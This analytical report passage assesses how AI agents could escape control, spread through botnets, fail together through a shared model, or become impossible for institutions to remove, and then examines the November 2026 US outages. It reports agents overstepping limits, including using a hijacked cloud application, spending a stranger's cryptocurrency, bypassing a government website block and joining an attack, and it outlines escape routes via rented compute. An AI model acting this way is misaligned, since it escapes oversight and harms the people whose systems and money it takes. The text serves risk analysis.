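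Controls on model access constrain attackers less if they steal that access, since the victims then pay for it. A provider can cut off a stolen account only after somebody notices the theft, and a person who leaves a model open on their own server may never check who uses it.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raises a stronger objection in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. He says that the best models need massive data centres, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. An escaped copy would therefore have few places to run. He overstates the difficulty for a single copy, because a data centre serves many users at once and one copy needs only part of it. But his objection is strong when applied to thousands of copies running at once.

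Thickstun would find a takeover more realistic if there were evidence that these models could replicate on other systems. Palisade's test provides some evidence of this for smaller open models. Those models can run on far more computers than the best models can, but they are worse at breaking in. An escaped swarm would therefore face a tradeoff between ability and places to run, though its options will get better as small models improve.

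Most computers in a botnet would not need to run an AI model. Sabin describes how researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm could take over people's WeChat accounts, read their private messages and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. A few agents could write and direct such a program, while the hijacked phones and computers ran only ordinary malware.

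If a few agents controlled a very large botnet, cutting off their models would leave the malware in place, though it could no longer adapt to new defences. Limits on computing power are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a scenario with millions of agents than one with a few agents and a very large botnet. There is no confirmed case of either scenario.

### Moving to other hardware

In Gulf News, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how an agent might escape its developer's control. In his scenario, an AI system tries to get around the rules to achieve its goals. It contacts a company that rents out computing power and finds a way to run there, so the developer can no longer switch it off. The agent pays for the service itself, or somebody else pays without realising it is there. It then spreads by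 hacking more hardware or by getting money, for example in Bitcoin.

Parts of this have happened separately. Agents at Hugging Face used a hijacked application on another company's cloud, and an OpenAI agent spent a stranger's cryptocurrency. Cases of LLMjacking, in which attackers use stolen credentials to run language models on someone else's account, show that the person who pays may not notice the theft for some time.

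Aguirre's account leaves out the need for model weights. To escape its developer's control, an agent that runs on a private model would have to steal the weights or switch to an open model, which would probably be less capable.

He also goes too far in saying that nobody could unplug the agent. Someone could ask the cloud company to close the account, much as Hugging Face turned to Modal for help in July. But somebody has to discover the agent and persuade the right company to act, which becomes harder with every additional company and country. Thickstun gives the example of an agent that people shut down in several places but that reappears in Russia, where they cannot reach it.

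### Assigned goals and poor security

Some experts object to describing the agents in these incidents as rogue. Misra told Gulf News that they "did exactly what they were trained to do". He blames extremely lax sandboxes and says the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, attributes the Hugging Face hack to negligence, not to a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he has little obvious reason to exaggerate the company's mistakes.

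Much of the evidence supports them, including OpenAI's decision to continue testing after clear warnings. But training can reward behaviour that developers don't want, and better security would not have changed the models.

An agent can do harm without having goals of its own. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an AI system told to collect data may break into websites to get it, and that one told to test security may do so by breaking it. Something close to his first example happened in June, when an OpenAI agent got around a block on a government website to download 24 years of hospital data. Vardi worries more about an out-of-control AI system causing an industrial disaster than about a takeover of the internet.

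Whether an agent has its own goals matters more for how long it keeps going. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a better score, so their access was of little use to them once the test ended. An agent whose goal required it to keep running would have a reason to hide, copy itself and return after people removed it. None of the documented incidents clearly involved such a goal.

People can also give an agent that aim. Skynet's operators ordered their agent to keep finding, infecting and reinfecting targets. If an agent like this worked and its operators lost the ability to stop it, it would be just as hard to remove as one that had developed the aim on its own. Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right about the cause of the July attack, but their argument is therefore less reassuring about loss of control.

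### One flaw in many copies

Agents could also cause a crisis without leaving the computers where people put them. If many organisations use the same model, a single flaw could make their agents fail together:

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents depend on one model or safety check | Observed | Auto mode gives very many Claude Code users much the same classifier |
| The same situation makes many of them act wrongly | Observed | Over 90% of the agents already established on the July message board joined the attack |
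| The trigger reaches agents at many organisations | Only in tests | Researchers demonstrated a self-spreading prompt in 2024 |
| The agents do widespread damage before people can respond | Not observed | Ordinary software has done this |
| People cannot repair or stop them | Not observed | None |

The July message board is imperfect evidence of a shared flaw. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model and faced similar tasks, but they also read each other's messages, so some may have joined only because others already had.

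An average failure rate gives no warning of this risk. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. That makes one expected failure a day, because 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The expected number is the same whether each agent fails for its own reasons or all of them share a flaw that has a 0.1% chance per day of being triggered. The possible days are very different:

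| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

With independent failures, the company's staff deal with about one broken agent a day while the other 999 keep working. With the shared flaw, nothing goes wrong for about 1,000 days on average, and then every agent fails at once. The staff have had no practice with handling failures, and no working agents remain to take over.

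A good record is also less reassuring when agents share a flaw. The company in the example would have a 69% chance of going a year without a failure. Its managers might reasonably conclude that the agents were safe and give them more access.

Using different models would reduce the risk of losing every agent at once. If the company moved half its agents to a second model with an unrelated flaw of the same size, it would still average one failure a day. The chance of losing at least 500 agents on the same day would double to about 0.2%, but the chance of losing all 1,000 would fall to one in a million. Real cases would fall between one shared flaw and two unrelated ones, since two models may have similar training data or use the same software tools.

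Misra's argument about the internet's diversity is less reassuring for AI agents, because agents on different routers and operating systems may all send their requests to the same few models.

A single fault in ordinary software can affect many organisations at once. Gulf News recalls that in 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world. In November 2026, researchers at the security company Report URI said that hackers had put malicious code into Optimizely, a website-testing tool that 178 organisations use, including CNN and the BBC. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that the code allegedly let the hackers steal data from visitors to those sites.

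A flawed agent may keep acting, unlike a faulty update, which usually makes computers stop working. The agent could send payments, delete records or change settings on a thousand systems before anyone realised that the errors had the same cause.

Dependence on one provider also has an advantage, because the provider can often repair or switch off every copy at once, which an owner of 1,000 unrelated programs cannot do. This makes lasting loss of control less likely than a short and very expensive accident, provided organisations can manage without their agents while the provider fixes them.

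### Institutions that cannot remove their agents

People can also lose control of agents gradually and without an attack, by passively ceding it. Aguirre, in CBS News, likens AI systems to an invasive species that displaces what was there before. An institution would go through several stages:

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over work that staff used to do | Observed | Claude writes over 80% of the code entering Anthropic's production software |
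| People stop checking most of the work | Observed | Of more than a billion automated decisions a month on Anthropic's internal platform, people review very few |
| Staff can no longer judge or redo the work | Not observed | None of the documented cases measured this |
| Removing the agents becomes too costly | Not observed | OpenAI could still suspend work with its most capable models for days |
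| The institution keeps agents that it knows are doing harm | Not observed | None |

None of these steps has been seen in tests but not in real use, because a laboratory cannot easily reproduce years of change in an institution. The evidence would have to come from organisations that tried to stop using agents and couldn't.

Suppose the invented water company with the invoice agent receives 4,000 invoices a month, and a clerk needs ten minutes for each. That is about 670 hours of work a month, enough for four full-time clerks. The agent takes over, and within two years three of the clerks have left. If the company then discovers that the agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier, it can switch the agent off in seconds. But the remaining clerk can process only about 960 invoices a month, so the backlog would grow by about 3,000 every month. Suppliers might then stop delivering chemicals and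 spare parts, so the managers may decide to keep the agent and accept the errors.

The company technically still has control because it can switch the agent off, but doing so would hurt it more than the agent's mistakes do, so it has lost much of its control in practice. It could avoid this by keeping enough trained staff and switching the agent off for a week each year to check that they can cope. That would cost money every year to prevent something that might never happen, so it would be easy to cut from the budget.

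This problem develops more slowly than a botnet and is usually easier to reverse, since the company can hire and train new clerks. It would be far more serious if every water company had made the same choice and trained clerks were no longer available. No survey shows how close any sector is to that point. Surveys that count organisations "scaling" agents do not ask whether those organisations could go back to working without them.

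Dependence also makes the other two routes more dangerous. A provider that discovers a shared flaw will hesitate to switch off its model if hospitals rely on it. An escaped agent would also be harder to cut off if it used a service that nobody is willing to interrupt.

### The November outages

In November 2026, several important American systems failed within days of each other. Microsoft's email went down first. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours on November 13, and that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. JPMorgan's banking services failed on November 16. Apple, the hotel company Marriott and a classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day.

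Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News on November 16 that "super intelligence" might be contributing to the outages. He was repeating an unnamed technology expert's theory that AI programs which write and correct their own code were causing knock-on failures in older systems. Mullin said the idea "kind of makes sense", but he didn't name any of these programs or give technical evidence. He also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks.

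Investigators and companies described more ordinary faults. The FAA inquiry focused on a router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas. The installation led to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded a government communications system and affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, Apple an internal update, and Microsoft a hidden defect that overwhelmed its servers under certain loads. The NSA said its network had degraded during scheduled maintenance. That network does not connect to the public internet, so an agent there is unlikely to have caused the problem.

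Four days later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause was still unclear. The company that owns the router's manufacturer said its equipment was working as configured. International Business Times UK reports that neither officials nor the companies had found evidence of malicious AI activity. The lack of evidence is good reason to reject Mullin's theory for now, though it leaves some outages unexplained.

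T.J. Marlin, chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, argued in the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable" and suggested a common cause, such as a shared supplier or AI. His claim depends on how often such systems normally fail, but he gives no figure. Suppose 500 American organisations are important enough for an outage to make national news. Six or more such outages would occur in about one week out of three if each organisation had one every two years, but in only about one week every 40 years if each had one every ten years.

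Even if the outages had a common cause, it would not have to be an agent. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said AI was finding weaknesses in so many systems that organisations had to install fixes quickly and often all at once. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also blamed the outages on many organisations updating old systems, though he did not blame AI. If Warner is right, AI contributed to the outages without any agent escaping control. A news report that "AI caused the outages" could mean this, an attack by criminals who used AI, or an agent acting by itself, and each would call for a different response.

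Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked how companies could rule out a cyberattack before they knew the cause. He is right to distrust a denial made before an investigation, though companies can sometimes rule out an attack early, for example when a failure begins just as their own staff install an update. Companies may also have reason to keep quiet, such as the risk of shareholder lawsuits.

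### Responding before the cause is clear

The attack on Hugging Face was easier to identify than the cause of the November outages. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but it didn't know whose system it was until OpenAI came forward, which criminals running the same agents would not have done.

That uncertainty could lead governments to respond badly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. Retaliation that made sense against a foreign government would not stop an agent that no government controlled, and it could start a second crisis.

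Many participants thought existing capabilities would be insufficient and an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about what a real attack would be like, because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread very widely. The exercise is better evidence of how officials might make decisions under pressure. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made in advance.

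*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing now in resilience, so that an AI system would have fewer weak points to attack. Much of this work can be done without knowing who or what the attacker will be. For example, a hospital that can operate for a week without its network is better prepared for an outage, whether the cause is an escaped agent, a criminal or a badly installed router.
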